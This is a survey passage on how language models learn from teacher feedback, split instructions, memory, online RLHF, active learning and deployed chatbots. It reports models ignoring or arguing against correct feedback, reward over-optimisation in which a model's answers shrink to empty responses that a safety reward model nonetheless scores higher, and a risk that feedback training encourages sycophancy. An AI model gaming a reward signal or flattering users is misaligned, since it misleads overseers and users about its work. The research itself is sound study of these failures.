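Student models often fail even when the teacher has the answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 and several Llama models ten attempts at each problem, with comments from GPT-4.1 mini. The teacher had the correct answer and, for some problem sets, a full solution. Scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best models ended 15 to 25 per cent below the level they would have reached if they had used all the feedback.

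Another model sorted the remaining failures of Claude 3.7 by cause. On the four sets examined, it attributed 63 to 100 per cent of these failures to the student not using clear and accurate feedback. The 100 per cent figures come from sets with few problems left, but the models also failed to use feedback on multiple-choice questions. They kept returning to one or two options that had already been marked wrong, although ruling out each wrong option on a four-option question would give the right answer by the fourth attempt.

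Jiang and colleagues could not find out why the models resisted correction. Models were no more likely to resist when they had been confident at first or when the topic was familiar, and different models kept failing on different questions. Having the model write 25 answers and discard any it had already tried helped, but did not close the gap.

These models are now old, but somewhat newer ones had the same weakness. Klissarov and colleagues found that GPT-5 usually improved more than Gemini 2.5 Pro over several rounds of feedback, but that both still left many hard problems unsolved. In one case, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash had to describe how the solution of an equation behaves at large distances. It assumed that the solution shrinks to zero, and the teacher told it that this was probably the mistake. The model argued against the hint and repeated its answer. After a second, more detailed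 hint, it gave the same answer without any reasoning.

### Turning fixed problems into lessons

Post-training that rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics problems usually gives it no practice in using a teacher's comments. In the Google DeepMind study *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) turned the same problems into conversations. The term "social meta-learning" comes from research on children, who have to learn how to learn from other people.

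The researchers started with 2,000 Omni-MATH problems with known answers. The student, Gemma 3 12B, attempted a problem, and a teacher with the correct answer commented on the attempt. Having the answer meant the teacher did not need to be better at mathematics than the student, so an unchanging copy of the student could act as the teacher. The conversation ended when the student solved the problem or had used four turns. The student earned a reward only if it solved the problem, and the reward was discounted by 30 per cent per turn.

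The student had eight conversations about each problem, and the training algorithm compared their rewards:

A = (r − average of the eight rewards) / (standard deviation of the eight rewards)

Training makes the student's messages in that conversation more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. Suppose two of the eight conversations succeed. Ignoring the discount, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an A of 1.7 and each failure gets −0.6. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal and the student learns nothing. Weston had noticed the same problem in beginners that learn only from praise. The teacher's comments make it more likely that at least one conversation succeeds, so the student can learn from problems it could not solve alone.

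The student kept improving for up to ten turns in tests, although its training conversations had at most four. Cook and colleagues compared it with a model that had practised single answers, with 32 answers per problem so that both used a similar amount of computation. The two did equally well at the first attempt, but the model trained on conversations pulled further ahead with each comment. A student trained on mathematics also became better at using comments on its computer programs, and one trained on programming became better at using comments on its mathematics.

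A stronger teacher made little difference during training but helped in the tests. A model can apparently learn to use feedback from a teacher of equal ability, but solving a particular problem may still require a teacher who understands it better.

Klissarov and colleagues, from the same laboratory, applied the method to Gemini 2.5 Flash with harder mathematics problems. With a teacher's help, the trained model nearly matched the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on a difficult mathematics test. It also improved in subjects it had not practised, from 42 to 56 per cent on Linguini, from 33 to 37 on Codeforces and from 20 to 24 on ARC-AGI-1. Training on single answers did not change the average of these three scores.

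They also trained a model to predict the teacher's comments, much as Weston's forward prediction had done with small networks. The model could then criticise its own attempts without a teacher. It solved more problems this way than a student did with a teacher who had the answer. This suggests that the model already had much of the knowledge it needed and had to learn how to apply it to its own mistakes.

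### Information that arrives in pieces

Besides correcting mistakes, a user may remember halfway through a conversation that she left out something important. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested this by splitting 600 complete instructions into pieces. One instruction concerns Jay, who can make 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes, and wants 60, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then mentions the other facts one at a time. If the user mentions the melting last, a model that has already answered will probably have said three hours.

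In more than 200,000 simulated conversations with fifteen models, performance fell by an average of 39 per cent when the information came one piece at a time. Models that received all the pieces at once, as a list, did 95 per cent as well as with the original instruction, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop. Performance fell even when the information was split into only two pieces.

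Laban and Hayashi ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile of scores) with bad ones (the 10th). The models had not become much less capable, since the score of a good run fell by only 16 per cent, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. Models tended to answer too early, assume missing details and then build on their own wrong answers. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better. Their answers were about a third longer, which left more room for assumptions.

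Repeating the facts helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59.1 per cent when the user gave the information in pieces, 76.6 per cent when she ended by listing everything she had said, and 90.9 per cent when the same list began a new conversation. The earlier exchange, including the model's own mistakes, therefore lowered the score by about 14 points even after the user had restated all the facts. Users of such a model may do better to start a new conversation with a complete request than to keep correcting it.

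Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the cause is a misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. This fits the small fall in the score of a good run. Training can remove most of the problem, at least in smaller models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained a copy of each model that saw a request in pieces to respond like a copy that saw the whole request at once. After this training, models with 3 to 14 billion weights did 92 to 100 per cent as well with a request in pieces as with a complete one. Chen and colleagues reported in May 2026 that even the leading models still had the weakness.

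### Teaching a model to ask

Jay's model could have avoided its mistake by asking whether anything else affected the number of snowballs. Cook and colleagues also tested their student on split instructions. Training on conversations raised its score on split mathematics problems from 62.7 to 69.9 per cent, while training on single answers raised it only to 63.7. All the training problems had been stated in full, so the student had learned something more general than how to respond to corrections.

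It still seldom asked questions. The lessons probably gave it little reason to, because a question used up a turn just as a wrong answer did, while a guess might be right and the teacher would comment on it either way.

The researchers therefore added a stage called Q-priming before the main training. They generated conversations in which they sometimes replaced a wrong answer with a question, often in early turns and less often later. To get useful questions, they showed the student model its failed attempt and the correct solution, and told it to write a question that would help. They then trained the student to imitate the successful conversations, without access to the solution, before it learned from rewards.

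The habit lasted through the rest of the training, and the student solved more mathematics problems than one prepared without the questions. On split instructions, the student made far fewer premature attempts and was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification. The small networks that Li and colleagues taught in 2016 learned when asking a question was worth losing points. A large model can learn to ask in much less restricted language, but Cook and colleagues did not measure how many of its questions a real user would find worth answering.

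### How a correction can outlast the conversation

Training improved the models' general ability to use feedback, but Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that corrections given after training still do not last beyond the conversation. The simplest remedy is to store those corrections in a memory.

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022), in *MemPrompt*, built an early version for GPT-3. In their example, a user asks what word is similar to "good", and GPT-3 gives a word that sounds similar, answering that the homophone of "good" is "wood". The user explains that "similar to" means "with similar meaning", and the software stores the question with this explanation. When the user later asks what word is similar to "surprised", the software matches this to the stored question and adds the explanation to the new question before sending it to GPT-3, which answers "amazed".

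GPT-3's output included its interpretation of the question, so the user could correct the misunderstanding without knowing a synonym for "good". However, the software also has to ignore notes that only look relevant, and preventing the next mistake is harder than repairing one. *Learning to Repair* (Tandon, Madaan and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier system by some of the same researchers. Feedback improved that system's repair of faulty plans by up to 30 points, but its avoidance of similar mistakes in new plans by at most 7.

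A stored correction can also go out of date. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that asks Kate for her favourite drink and notes that it is Coke. The next day she is sleepy, the assistant brings Coke, and she tells it that she prefers tea when she is sleepy. On the third day it brings tea, but by then she prefers coffee. After each correction, the software looks for the most similar note. If that note is similar enough, a language model rewrites it to include the new information. Otherwise, the software adds a new note.

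Liang and colleagues tested such assistants on household tasks with 40 simulated users, whose preferences changed partway through. An assistant that asked questions before acting, but ignored corrections afterwards, chose correctly 54 per cent of the time before the change and 36 per cent after it. An assistant with no memory scored 45 per cent after the change. The first assistant had stopped asking questions because its outdated notes seemed to answer them all. Assistants that also learned from corrections scored between 68 and 71 per cent both before and after the change.

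### Whether memory systems learn from feedback

Several companies and research groups have built more elaborate memory systems, which summarise, link and reorganise what users tell them. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback on some tasks helps these systems do better on others. It combined eleven data sets in two languages, covering legal, academic and general tasks. A language model played the user and criticised each system's answers to four fifths of the tasks, and the researchers then tested the system on the rest. People found it hard to tell the simulated criticism from human criticism.

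Memory usually helped, but none of the three advanced systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) consistently did better than plain retrieval, which stores past conversations unchanged and searches them for similar cases. On tasks with a short request and a long answer, the model did best with no memory at all. Scores rose and fell as feedback accumulated, especially on legal and academic tasks, so more teaching did not reliably improve the assistant. MemoryOS usually took more than 17 seconds to store the material for each case.

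Ai and colleagues think the systems treat everything as facts to look up. A fact such as a user's address is useful whenever someone asks for it, but a criticism such as "you cited the wrong kind of precedent" is useful only if the system recognises when it might make the same mistake again. The advanced systems did beat a simple keyword search on one data set of questions about long conversations, the kind of task their developers designed them for. The main experiments used a model with only 8 billion weights, and a larger model might make better use of the same notes. Another option is to train the lessons into the weights. Researchers have compared this with stored memory in a system called OpenClaw-RL.

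### What the students already knew

In all of these experiments, programs or models played the teacher or the user, whereas a person might skim a long proof and comment on the wrong line. The tasks used to train and test corrections also had answers that a program could check, so the results provide little evidence about teaching a model to be tactful.

Because the answers were checked and the conversation ended as soon as the student was right, the teacher commented only on wrong answers, and the student never had a reason to defend its answer. Outside the laboratory, users sometimes object to correct answers. Klissarov and colleagues acknowledge that their training might encourage sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

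The experiments don't test whether corrections could replace the human judgements used in post-training, because most of the students had already been post-trained. They offer even less support for replacing pretraining. On Omni-MATH, the smallest Llama model reached 28 per cent with its best teacher, while Qwen 3.5 27B reached 73 per cent with itself as teacher.

Jiang and colleagues also asked their models to multiply five-digit numbers. With feedback, both versions of Claude 3.7 got almost every answer right. The researchers then changed the rules, so that the models had to treat ordinary-looking numbers as if they were written in base 16. After ten attempts with feedback, no model got more than 20 per cent right. This was partly because the teacher also struggled with the unfamiliar arithmetic, but the models still did worse than its feedback made possible.

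## Experiments on how few human judgements a pretrained model needs

The weak claim, that a teacher could replace the large sets of human judgements used in post-training, is easier to test than the strong one because researchers can count the judgements. LIMA, a 2023 study by Chunting Zhou and colleagues, gave an early sign that a pretrained model might need few examples. They trained a large pretrained model to imitate about 1,000 carefully chosen answers, and it became a usable assistant without RLHF. They reasoned that the model had already gained its knowledge in pretraining and only had to learn a style for presenting it from the examples.

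LIMA's examples were demonstrations that the researchers had collected in advance. Later experiments count the judgements a teacher makes of the model's own attempts, which is closer to teaching. The number needed depends heavily on when the teacher makes them.

### Old responses and current ones

In offline RLHF, developers collect all the comparisons before they train anything. People therefore judge only responses from the starting model, and the reward model stays fixed while developers use it to train the language model.

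Suppose the starting model answers simple questions in 200 to 400 words, and people usually prefer the shorter answer. The reward model learns that shorter is better. Training cuts the answers to 100 words, then 50, then five. Nobody has compared a five-word answer with a 50-word one, so the reward model extrapolates and gives the five-word answer the higher score.

Online RLHF collects the comparisons during training. The model responds to a small batch of requests, people compare the responses, and an algorithm slightly adjusts both the reward model and the language model. The adjusted language model then responds to the next batch. In the example, people would soon be comparing 50-word answers with five-word ones, and their choices would correct the reward model. Periodic RLHF is a compromise: developers retrain both models from their starting points after every large batch. More frequent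 retraining works better but takes more computation.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used a model with 11 billion weights in place of human judges and trained a smaller reward model to predict its choices. The reward model's predictions became less accurate as the responses of the language model being trained became less similar to those in the original data.

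They also compared two groups of language models that relied on the same original choices. One group trained on its own responses, scored by the reward model, and the other trained directly on the recorded pairs without generating new responses. At the same distance from the starting model, the first group generally did better, and its peak performance was higher on all four data sets.

A wider variety of responses did not explain this. The researchers saved everything one learner had written, along with the judgements, and trained another learner on it in random order. On three of the four data sets, the second learner did little better than one trained on the original pairs. Pairs written by an already well-trained model did not help much either. A judgement seems most useful when it concerns something the learner is currently likely to write.

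*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why an online learner can need fewer comparisons. If all the responses come from one fixed model, the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many. An online learner can use its first batch of comparisons to move towards better responses. Its next batch then contains more responses like the ones it should eventually produce, so it learns more about them from the judgements.

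### 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000

The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026), which combined online training with active learning. The learner was a Gemma model with 9 billion weights that had gone through pretraining and instruction tuning but not RLHF. Training used 200,000 requests on subjects such as writing, coding and science. The judge was a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices.

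For each request, the learner writes 16 responses, which make 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 reward estimates then predicts how likely the judge is to prefer one response to the other in each pair. The software sends the judge the pair on which these predictions vary most. After 64 such choices, it updates the models and starts on the next 64 requests.

Each of the 100 estimates adds two small networks to a shared reward model. One has random weights that never change, and the other learns from the judge's choices. At first the random networks make the estimates differ. As the choices accumulate, the trainable networks learn to compensate for these differences, and the estimates converge for the kinds of response the judge has already compared.

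One request asked whether a remark about water-rich foods was positive or negative. The table shows two pairs of responses to that request in a hypothetical case with only three estimates of the chance that the judge prefers the first response. The percentages are invented.

| Pair | Three estimates | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" and "Positive sentiment" | 48%, 50%, 52% | 50% | 0.0003 |
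| "Positive" and "Neutral" | 20%, 50%, 80% | 50% | 0.06 |

A single reward model might give the two responses in each pair an even chance of being preferred, which leaves the learner no basis for choosing between the pairs. The models in the ensemble all rate the first two responses about equally good, but their estimates for the second pair differ, so the learner requests a human judgement on the second pair.

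If the judge prefers "Positive" to "Neutral", a learner that initially trusted the three estimates equally could weight them by the probability each had given to this choice. The real system retrains the networks instead of weighting them. In this example, the weights would become 13, 33 and 53 per cent, and the combined prediction would rise from 50 to 62 per cent. The same calculation for the first pair moves the prediction only from 50 to 50.05 per cent, so an answer about that pair would have been almost useless. The chosen question is also easier for a person to answer, because they could only guess between "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

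The language model learns from the reward model's predictions. If p is the predicted chance that one response beats another, the training signal for that response is

p − ½ + ε,

where ε is a small positive number. Without ε, a response with a 70 per cent chance of winning gets +0.2 and its rival gets −0.2. Training makes the first more probable and the second less probable. Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could delay the collapse by training more slowly, but this reduced performance. Adding ε prevented the collapse without that cost. If ε were 0.02, the two signals would be +0.22 and −0.18. One possible reason this works is that making a response less probable doesn't tell the model what to write instead, so too much of it can push the model towards text that nobody has judged.

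The researchers measured the win rate on 1,000 new requests. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, their method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. At one comparison a minute, one person could make 20,000 comparisons in about 42 eight-hour days, or two months of working days, while 200,000 would take about 417 days.

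The online method saves human time by using more computation. It generates 16 responses to each request on which it seeks a judgement and another 16 to a request it trains on without one, for a total of 640,000 responses for 20,000 comparisons. Sutton's argument about cost supports using more computation to save human time.

Better questions may not account for the whole tenfold reduction in human judgements. The offline learner trained on one random pair of its responses at a time, while the online learner also trained on the best and worst of 16 responses, as scored by the reward model. Asghari and colleagues report the tenfold reduction only for the complete method.

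The simulator also made the task easier. It provided both the training feedback and the final evaluation, so the learner had to satisfy only one judge. Its choices were partly random but always followed the same underlying scores, whereas real people disagree with one another, change their minds and get tired. The simulator had itself been trained on human choices, but this matters less than it did for the BabyLM teachers, because a real person in its place would already have preferences.

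### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues expect the advantage to grow, so that a million comparisons with their method would match a billion offline. One person would need nearly six years without a day off for the million, and about 5,700 years for the billion. This is an extrapolation from a curve fitted to the measured win rates:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^−b

Here n is the number of comparisons, and a and b are fitted separately for each method. A larger b means the win rate approaches 100 per cent faster as comparisons accumulate.

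The study had only 200,000 training requests, so the projection extends the online curve at least fivefold and the offline curve 5,000-fold. The projection is also sensitive to b. For the gain to grow from 10 at 20,000 comparisons to 1,000 at a million, b has to be about 2.2 times as large for the online method as for the offline one. If it were 1.5 times as large, the gain at a million would be about 70. That would still be a large gain, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is closer to the truth.

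### Rising scores and falling quality

The answers that shrink to five words are an example of over-optimisation, in which training keeps raising a reward model's score after the quality it is supposed to measure has started to fall. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small Gemma model trained on its own current responses and a reward model designed to assess safety judged them. The average response shrank from 206 characters to 97 after 100 training steps, 59 after 200 and 4 after 300. From step 500, every sampled response was empty, yet the win rate had risen from 50 to over 70 per cent.

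The judge may have favoured empty responses because they are harmless. Another model, trained with a weaker judge, talked about an election when asked what naphthalene does. Judging a model's current responses therefore helps only if the judge can detect what is wrong with them. A person would presumably have objected to the first blank answer.

In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained models on two tasks whose answers no program can check. Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research. A stronger model stood in for the expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans. It wrote a detailed critique of each text and scored it out of 100. Because the experiments treated expert time as scarce, a copy of the model being trained acted as the grader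 and supplied most of the scores used in training.

Their curves show the grader's and the expert's scores rising together at first. Within a few hundred steps, the expert's score starts to fall while the grader's keeps rising. The turning point varies between runs, even when only the random seed differs.

Training that raises the grader's average score can at first raise the expert's too, and later lower it. Training makes a story more probable in proportion to how far the grader's score for it is above average. The expert's average score then changes roughly in proportion to the average product of the two judges' deviations from their own averages. Suppose the grader's scores for three stories deviate by +10, 0 and −10, and the expert's by +6, −2 and −4. The products are 60, 0 and 40, so the expert's average score rises. Suppose the learner later picks up habits that only the grader scores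 highly. The grader's deviations are again +10, 0 and −10, but the expert's are −5, +1 and +4. The products are now −50, 0 and −40, so the expert's average score falls.

Developers could watch the agreement between grader and expert for a warning, but Ye and Benton needed about 1,000 expert samples to measure it cleanly. Their calculation also usually predicted improvement even while the expert's score was falling. This may be because some failures, such as incoherent or extremely long stories, appeared suddenly.

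### Going back to the expert

Ye and Benton first measured the gains from unlimited expert attention. When the expert scored every training response, roughly 100,000 in all, the average score the expert gave rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. Training against the untaught grader, and stopping before the decline, achieved 8 per cent of that gain for stories and 39 per cent for plans.

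They then tried alternating training with new rounds of critiques from the expert model. The expert critiques some texts, and ten of the critiques form the basis of a rubric, a set of written marking instructions for the grader. The learner trains against the grader for 50 steps at a time, and after each round the expert scores about 100 new texts. Training continues until the expert's scores clearly fall. It then stops promptly, because the damage is hard to reverse, and fresh critiques go into a new rubric.

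This loop recovered up to 35 per cent of the possible gain, with about 50 times fewer expert samples for stories and 30 times fewer for plans. Most of the samples were used to check for over-optimisation and to choose between rubrics. Later rubrics added little to the first, and for plans the untaught grader had done just as well.

Changing the grader's weights worked much better. In these runs, the researchers trained the grader to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, then retrained it on new ones every few hundred steps without waiting for a decline.

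| Learner | Expert samples at the start | Added at each update | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 20,000 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9,000 | 4,500 | about 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3,000 | 1,500 | about 80% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 3,000 | 1,500 | 100% |

Qwen3-8B reached full performance with a third as many expert samples as constant expert scoring required, and Haiku 4.5 did so with a tenth as many. To reach 80 per cent of full performance, Qwen3-8B needed as few as a twentieth as many. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between results mean little.

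The written critiques were essential. A grader trained only on the expert's scores, with as many samples as the largest Qwen run, remained useful for fewer than 200 steps after each update before over-optimisation set in. In a smaller experiment, a grader trained only on the critiques did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. A score of 62 doesn't show whether the plot or the prose was at fault. These results fit the theory of Xu and colleagues, in which comments can make learning much easier than scores do.

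A critique also takes longer to produce than a comparison. If a human expert needed 20 minutes to read a story and write about it, the 3,000 critiques at the start of the smallest run would take 125 eight-hour days, three times as long as 20,000 one-minute comparisons. Sample counts therefore understate the human time that written feedback requires. Written feedback is most useful where experts are few and a preference alone would leave out most of what they know.

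One further test supports judging the learner's current responses. The researchers restarted the learner with graders saved at different stages. Graders from the second and third rounds led to the full gain, but the grader that had seen only the original model's stories did not. The later graders had also learned from more critiques, so newer stories may not fully explain the difference. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly found in simulations that over-optimisation became less severe with each round of new judgements, though the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

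### Whether choosing the questions helps

Asghari and colleagues chose each comparison for how much information they expected it to provide. Ye and Benton tested whether choosing stories carefully would improve the grader's instructions. From a pool of about 100 stories, they picked five to ten either at random, or because the grader's scores for them varied most when it was asked repeatedly, or because the grader and the expert disagreed most about them. All three methods produced graders that agreed with the expert about equally well. Agreement differed more between two sets of instructions based on the same stories than between the averages for the selection methods.

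These results conflict less than they seem to. Ten stories may reveal the expert's main preferences however they are chosen, in which case the wording of the instructions matters more. Asghari and colleagues trained weights on thousands of choices, and the benefit of avoiding uninformative questions can accumulate over that many. They also measured uncertainty by how much separately trained estimates disagreed, which they tend to do where the learner has seen too few examples. Ye and Benton used the variation in one grader's repeated scores, which is partly due to chance. They also didn't test selection in the runs that changed the grader's weights, which were the successful ones.

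In *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026) cite earlier findings that carefully selecting training samples did no better than choosing them at random on language generation tasks with 100 to 500 samples. In their own experiments, neither the informativeness nor the diversity of the samples correlated with the results. The order of the samples and their interaction with the pretraining data had more influence.

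It can also fail with tens of thousands. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) collected responses from 30 language models and compared rules for choosing which two another language model should judge. The table shows how much an 8-billion-weight model improved on four tests after training directly on the chosen pairs, and how much a separate reward model improved. All scores run from 0 to 1.

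| Rule for choosing the pair | Gain in the language model | Gain in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| The most uncertain pair | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| A probably good response and a probably bad one | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| The largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The second rule is the closest to Asghari and colleagues' method. It did worse than random choice for the language model, and its small difference from random choice for the reward model is within the range that Melikidze and colleagues attribute to chance. The rules that selected for a large difference in quality did far better. A language model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules outperformed one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

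The training method probably explains much of this disagreement. Melikidze and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the other. The language model therefore learns directly from the pairs the judge sees, and it learns little from two responses of similar quality. In the work of Asghari and colleagues, uncertain pairs improved a separate reward model, which then selected high-scoring and low-scoring responses for the language model to train on.

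Zhao and Jun argue that a learner should ask about pairs whose winner it can't yet predict, which is almost the opposite of looking for large differences. Suppose the learner estimates that one response leads another by 2 points, give or take 1.5, and that in a second pair the lead is 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first estimate is less precise, but its winner is clear, so the learner should ask about the second pair. In an artificial example with 100 independent kinds of comparison, one of them a near-tie with a lead of 0.1, their rule needs on the order of 200 answers, compared with 10,000 for a rule that considers only precision.

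They were trying to build a reward model that predicts the winner of every pair, however close. A dialogue agent has an easier task, because ranking two responses wrongly does little harm when they are almost equally good.

Looking for large differences doesn't always work either. Oh and colleagues tested a rule that picked the requests to which the model's responses were least predictable, then the pairs of responses with the largest estimated difference in quality. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Qwen3-1.7B had a win rate of 85 per cent on requests that tested harmlessness when the choice was random, but only 66 per cent with the rule. A round of selection and training also took 20 times as long with the rule. All the candidate responses came from the learner itself, so they probably differed less in quality than responses from 30 models of different sizes. The rule's one benefit was that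 it prevented some of the collapses that occurred in the weakest model.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the DeepMind researchers, provides the best evidence that choosing queries well helps by itself. The researchers kept the language model fixed and trained only the reward model. Choosing queries by uncertainty still achieved high performance with far fewer queries, and this gain could not have come from training the language model on new responses. The result depended on both how they estimated uncertainty and how they used it to choose queries.

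Rules that select for large differences might have an even greater advantage with human judges than in these simulations. People can usually tell a good answer from a bad one quickly, but they are slow and inconsistent when two answers are nearly tied. If difficult questions took twice as long to answer, a learner that halved the number of questions by asking only difficult ones would save its teacher no time.

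## Methods and systems that learn from their users after release

A paid judge's time is expensive even if the learner chooses its questions well. Users of a released agent rephrase requests, complain and correct mistakes because they want a better answer, so a system that could learn from those messages would get feedback almost free. Jason Weston, who had taught small networks with scripted teachers in 2016, helped build most of the early systems that tried this with people.

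### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes a "self-feeding" chatbot for small talk. It picked each reply from about 128,000 lines that people had written in earlier conversations. A second network estimated from the user's answer whether she was satisfied. If she seemed satisfied, her answer became a new example for the chatbot to imitate. If not, the chatbot apologised and asked what it should have said instead.

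One user asked the chatbot whether it liked the beach or the woods for a picnic, and it replied that it was going to the doctor about its knees. She wrote that this made no sense. When the chatbot asked for help, she explained that it could have chosen the beach or the woods. Her answer was a useful hint, but the chatbot couldn't have used it word for word as a reply. In a sample of 200 such answers, only 53 per cent would have worked that way. Hancock and colleagues therefore trained the chatbot to predict the users' answers, much as Weston's networks had predicted a teacher's reply.

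The table shows how often the chatbot could pick a person's real reply out of 20 candidates.

| Training examples | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| 20,000 lines of conversation between people | 30.3 |
| The same, plus 20,000 more such lines | 36.2 |
| The same 20,000, plus 60,000 messages from satisfied users | 35.4 |
| The same 20,000, plus 40,000 answers to the chatbot's question | 36.7 |
| The same 20,000, plus 60,000 messages and 60,000 answers | 39.7 |
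| 131,000 lines of conversation between people | 44.7 |
| The same, plus 60,000 messages and 60,000 answers | 46.3 |

An answer to the chatbot's question taught it about half as much as an extra line of conversation between two people. The answer taught it about three times as much as a message from a satisfied user, probably because the answer dealt with a mistake the chatbot had just made. Once the chatbot had plenty of ordinary conversation to learn from, all the feedback together added only 1.6 points.

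The researchers simulated a release with paid crowdworkers, who gave the first 40,000 answers in 17,250 conversations, or about one for every four messages they wrote. Unpaid users might not tolerate so many apologies from the system.

The experiment also tested when a learner should ask. Active learning would suggest asking when the network is unsure of its reply, but even at the best setting, only 39 per cent of the replies flagged this way were real mistakes. Small talk allows many good replies, so a network may be unsure simply because two replies are equally acceptable, such as saying it loves seafood or saying it hates it. The network that used the user's reaction to detect mistakes did far better after training on just 1,000 rated examples. It caught 84 per cent of the mistakes, and 84 per cent of the replies it flagged were mistakes.

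### Lines from a fantasy game

*Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning* (Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues, 2020) describes a free role-playing game, set in a medieval fantasy world, that gave unpaid users a reason to keep talking to a model. The player and the model each took a character and spoke six lines. A total of 13,188 people took part, and the model learned to imitate their lines.

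The first version learned its role from dialogues between crowdworkers. It picked the player's real next line out of 20 candidates 81.6 per cent of the time. Adding 51,000 lines from players raised this to 84.6 per cent. Another 180,000 lines, about three and a half times as many, raised it by the same three points, to 87.6 per cent.

The researchers paid only for advertisements, which came to a fifth of the crowdworkers' price per line. Training on players' lines also improved the model more. The researchers could have matched the accuracy from the whole crowdworker data set by spending less than an eighth as much on the game. Part of the reason is that the test data also came from the game, where players talk about different things than crowdworkers do. Players used the word "stab" 8.5 times as often, for example, and talked about the harvest less.

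This was a cheap way to collect data, but players didn't correct the model. Imitation worked only because the players and the model had the same role, whereas an assistant that imitated its users would give instructions instead of following them.

The game could measure whether people wanted to continue, which a fixed test can't. Training on players' lines raised the share who continued to another scene by 1.3 percentage points, while using a larger model lowered it by 3.2 points. The larger model contradicted itself and strayed off topic less often, but testers found it repetitive or boring more than twice as often.

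### BlenderBot 3 and the thumbs-down button

In August 2022, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on a public website. The largest version had 175 billion weights and could search the internet. Users could mark any message with a thumbs up or a thumbs down and say why they disliked it (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). The model did not change as people used it, because Meta planned to retrain it in large batches.

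The researchers had first compared several kinds of feedback, using crowdworkers and a model with 3 billion weights. People judged 33.2 per cent of that model's replies good before it learned from any feedback.

| Feedback used in training | Good replies, % |
|---|---|
| Comments in the user's own words | 37.0 |
| Thumbs up or down | 37.8 |
| A better reply | 40.3 |
| A correction to the step that failed, such as a better search query | 42.0 |
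| Corrections to steps, and thumbs up or down | 47.0 |

The most useful feedback came from people who could see whether the system had searched for the wrong thing or misused what it found. Most chatbot users would see only a bad answer.

Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 conversations between the public and the bot from the first three and a half months. Users rated about 4.5 per cent of the bot's messages. Some users were trying to provoke or mislead it, and even sincere ratings were unreliable. When crowdworkers judged the same messages, they approved of 90 per cent of those that users had liked, 83 per cent of those that nobody had rated, and 53 per cent of those that users had marked as nonsensical.

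Training directly on these ratings brought no significant gain, so the researchers trained a reward model to rate every message in the log. When trained on 94,428 ratings from users, the reward model matched the judgements of a panel of crowdworkers 80.7 per cent of the time. When trained on 22,928 judgements from paid crowdworkers, it matched the panel 88.8 per cent of the time. The test favours the paid judgements because crowdworkers also decided which ratings were correct. Still, the paid judgements gave a better result with about a quarter as many examples, so free feedback is not necessarily better value.

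The final system, BlenderBot 3x, used both sources along with existing safety data. Evaluators judged 94.4 per cent of its replies good, compared with 85.3 per cent for BlenderBot 3, so it made fewer than half as many bad ones. Paid judgements contributed to this improvement, so it isn't evidence that users can replace paid judges. The paper appeared ten months after the launch, long after the first users had given their feedback.

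### One correction in OpenClaw-RL

Newer methods can learn from a correction within a few conversations. OpenClaw is a personal agent that carries out tasks on the user's computer. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) connected it to a model with 4 billion weights that kept training while people used it. Their method treats the user's next message as feedback on the agent's last reply, so it needs no rating buttons.

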